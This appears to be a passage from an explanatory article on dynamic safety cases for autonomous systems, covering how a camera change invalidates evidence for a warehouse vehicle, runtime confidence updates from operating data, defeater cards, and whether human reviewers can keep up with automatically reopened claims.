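| Brake tests (review) | Nothing, unless the new mounting changes the vehicle's weight or power supply | Stopping distances | An engineer confirms that they still apply |
| Detector tests (invalid) | Detection rates, robustness proofs and the 7-pixel limit | The 95% requirement, the list of conditions and the labelling rules | Set the 5-pixel limit, label new test images, retrain if necessary and run the release test |
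| Pseudo-labels (retest) | The teacher's measured error rates, if it is to label new images | Checked labels on the old images, for training only | Hand-label a sample of new images, with enough partly hidden people, before using the teacher again |
| Anomaly threshold (invalid) | The 1% false-alarm limit and the detection rates for staged faults | The list of faults to stage | Score 999 new normal scenes, reset the threshold, then repeat the smoke, flour and lens trials |
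| Simulator (retest) | Its imitation of the old detector's errors and delays | Measurements of the brakes, floor and racks | Enter the new detector's errors, repeat the policy's verification and retrain if it fails |
| Driving records (retest) | Positions of people as the old detector reported them, and any coverage map based on them | What the drivers did, and the recorded collisions and near misses | Drive some trips with both cameras and correct or discard records where the two disagree |
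| Joint failures of camera and scanner (invalid) | The count of people both missed | Tests of the scanner alone | Test both on the same new scenes |
| Explanation tool (retest) | Results of the tests with planted habits | Explanations of past incidents, marked with the old camera's version | Repeat the tests with new images |

The makers must measure the new detector's errors before they can update the simulator, and they must update the simulator before they can verify the policy. A retrained policy may also trigger the fallback controller more often, so the makers need to measure the controller's takeover rate again.

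The simulator is the easiest entry to miss, because its evidence depends on the camera only through the detector. If its file lists "detector error model, version 3" and nobody has recorded that this model depends on the camera, a search for "camera" won't find the simulator. Srivastava's scheme treats undeclared dependencies as defects, and it requires a retest of evidence with no declared dependencies after any change larger than a patch. It doesn't model how small patches accumulate, so a team has to set its own limit on them.

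Rollback protects less here than it does after a bad software update. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) points out that replacing a robot's gripper can invalidate behaviour that a software rollback can't restore. Likewise, reinstalling the old detector wouldn't bring back the old camera. The makers should keep some of the old cameras until the new evidence is complete.

### Claims that update from operating data

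The camera change is visible, but floors wear and work habits shift without anyone filing a change request. A dynamic safety case links claims to operating data so that engineers can notice when such changes undermine the claims. Ewen Denney, Ganesh Pai and Ibrahim Habli introduced the idea in 2015, according to Herd and Heinemann's *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026).

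The invented stopping claim assumes that the vehicle brakes from top speed within 1.2 metres. The makers could link this assumption to the claim as follows:

1. The vehicle measures its braking distance at every full stop and sends the result to the safety case, marked with the claim it concerns.
2. A worn floor lengthens the distance to 1.35 metres, so the monitor reopens the claim.
3. The vehicle automatically lowers its top speed to 1.4 metres a second, which brings the total stopping distance, including the 0.4-second delay, back below 1.8 metres.
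4. An engineer finds the cause and decides whether to repair the floor, change the brakes or keep the lower speed.

Different claims need different kinds of update:

| Claim | Update | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| The vehicle brakes within 1.2 metres | After every full stop | Software may lower the speed; an engineer restores it |
| The camera finds the people that the scanner finds | Continuously, with a daily total | Software raises the alarm; an engineer investigates |
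| The detector passed its tests | When the model or camera changes | The verification team |
| The test images represent the warehouse | At scheduled reviews | People who know the warehouse |
| The hazard list is complete, and half a metre is enough | After incidents and at scheduled reviews | Safety engineers and workers' representatives |

Herd and Heinemann built a version that also adjusts the confidence in a claim. They divide confidence into belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which add up to 1. For r successes and s failures, these are

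r/(r + s + 2), s/(r + s + 2) and 2/(r + s + 2)

The example is a detector for traffic cones around roadworks. In testing it found 2,334 cones and missed 106, which gives a belief of 0.956. In use, a monitor examines ten frames at a time. A set with no violations raises belief slightly, while any violation immediately moves some belief to disbelief. When the detector missed several cones in a driving simulator, belief in the claim fell and then slowly recovered.

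Under the monitor's rule, a frame is a violation only if the detector misses at least half of the cones in range, so a detector that missed two of every five cones in every frame would never trigger a penalty. As printed, the rule also counts a frame with no cones as a success, so an hour on a road without cones would raise confidence in the cone detector. The simulator supplied every cone's position, but a real vehicle would need another source for that information. Herd and Heinemann acknowledge that they treat successive sets of frames as independent and that choosing thresholds may take extensive tuning.

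### Recording doubts and closing them

Monitors can only test doubts that someone has thought of. Safety engineers use the term "defeater" for a reason that a claim might be false or that its evidence might not support it. For example, the claim "The drone can fly safely in the current wind" has the defeater "unless the wind is stronger higher up".

Teams often record defeaters badly or lose track of them. In *Defeater Cards*, Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026) drew 16 documentation criteria from 46 papers and turned them into a standard card. It has fields for the claim in question, the reason for the doubt, who raised it, when and where it applies, and what the team did about it. A defeater's status can be open, mitigated or residual (some risk remains).

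One of their cards concerns a drone that combines radar, radio signals and a camera to avoid other aircraft. The safety argument assumes that combining sensors makes detection more reliable, but combining badly calibrated sensors can amplify errors they share. The problem appeared in 15 of 100 test missions. The team's remedy stops the camera from pointing too close to the sun. This addresses glare, one of the listed triggers, but not poor calibration, which the card gives as the underlying reason, so Gohar and colleagues rightly leave the status open.

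A team can close a defeater by gathering new evidence, changing the system or narrowing the claim. Suppose an engineer doubts that the invented vehicle's new camera can see people against a bright loading door. The makers could test it with 60 different people at the door. If it detected all of them, the 95% upper bound on its miss rate would be about 5%. They could also fit a blind to the door or exclude that aisle from the operating domain. If they accept the remaining risk, they should record who accepted it and what measurement would lead them to reopen the question.

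Closed defeaters have dependencies too. If the makers had used images from the old camera to close a doubt about white overalls, fitting the new camera would reopen that doubt.

### Working tools and proposals

Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases*, combined formal verification with a safety case for a simulated nuclear inspection robot. When an engineer saves changes to the list of required properties, their plugin runs the model checker PRISM and rebuilds the argument, giving each property a sub-claim and its result. They also planned tags that would link claims to monitors, mark reopened claims and estimate the cost of new evidence. Engineers still insert those tags by hand, and the parts of the system that would use them during operation don't exist yet.

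As in the York vehicle study, one printed formula doesn't match its description. The property is supposed to guarantee that warning-level radiation always puts the robot into its caution mode, but the formula requires only that the two occur together at least once. A robot that reacted to the first warning and ignored the rest would satisfy it, and the plugin would reproduce the mistake with every update.

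*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a wider arrangement in which one tool builds the safety case, another lets regulators or accredited assessors check it, and a registry stores the approved versions.

| Work | What exists | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Abeywickrama and colleagues | A plugin that rebuilds arguments from PRISM results | Updates during operation; learned components |
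| Herd and colleagues | Released code and results for one detector | Combining the contracts of several parts |
| Herd and Heinemann | Confidence updates in a driving simulator | Trials on real vehicles |
| Gohar and colleagues | A card template and 14 completed cards | Studies of whether the cards help users |
| Srivastava | Written rules and a script for an invented refund agent | Any test of whether the rules improve decisions |
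| Lee and colleagues | Templates and a case study of a government tender system | The builder, checker and registry as a working whole |

The wider literature has the same imbalance. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde, 2026) reviews 44 studies of how teams deploy and monitor models. Many propose designs or prototypes, but few report long-term use in production. Two, one on railways and one on aviation, connect the deployment pipeline to certification, so that monitoring results can trigger new evidence and a new safety assessment. The reviewers often disagreed at first about which papers qualified, so the exact count matters less than the overall pattern.

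### Can automatic updates outpace reviewers?

Critics can object that automatic updating makes a weak argument look well maintained. For example, confidence in a cone detector can rise because the road is empty, or a formula can set too weak a requirement. Gohar and colleagues warn of "defeater hacking", in which a team makes its argument look robust by recording many minor doubts and omitting the serious ones.

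Reviewers may also be unable to keep up with reopened claims. If 200 vehicles each caused one claim to be reopened a month, and each claim took two hours to review, the work would occupy two and a half full-time engineers. Nirujan and colleagues report that some teams ignore their monitors or switch them off because they get repeated alerts with no clear action to take.

The usual approach is for software to prepare decisions and people to make them. In Srivastava's scheme, the register flags when someone must review an authorisation but doesn't carry out the review. If there are more alerts than reviewers can handle, the overload is reported to a higher authority. *From Safety Documentation to Safety Knowledge Support* (2026) describes a language model that would propose changes to a medical device's safety file, for instance after an update to an infusion pump's alarm. Experts would have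 to review each proposal before it entered the file. Abeywickrama and colleagues would automate updates to low-impact claims and keep manual review for high-stakes ones.

These replies work only if the reviewers have time to disagree with the software. A safety case that nobody updates is no safer, since it can contain the same weak arguments and also become outdated. The best compromise is to let the software reopen a claim, lower a speed limit or withdraw a vehicle from an aisle without waiting for anyone, but to let only a named person who has examined the evidence close a doubt or relax a limit.
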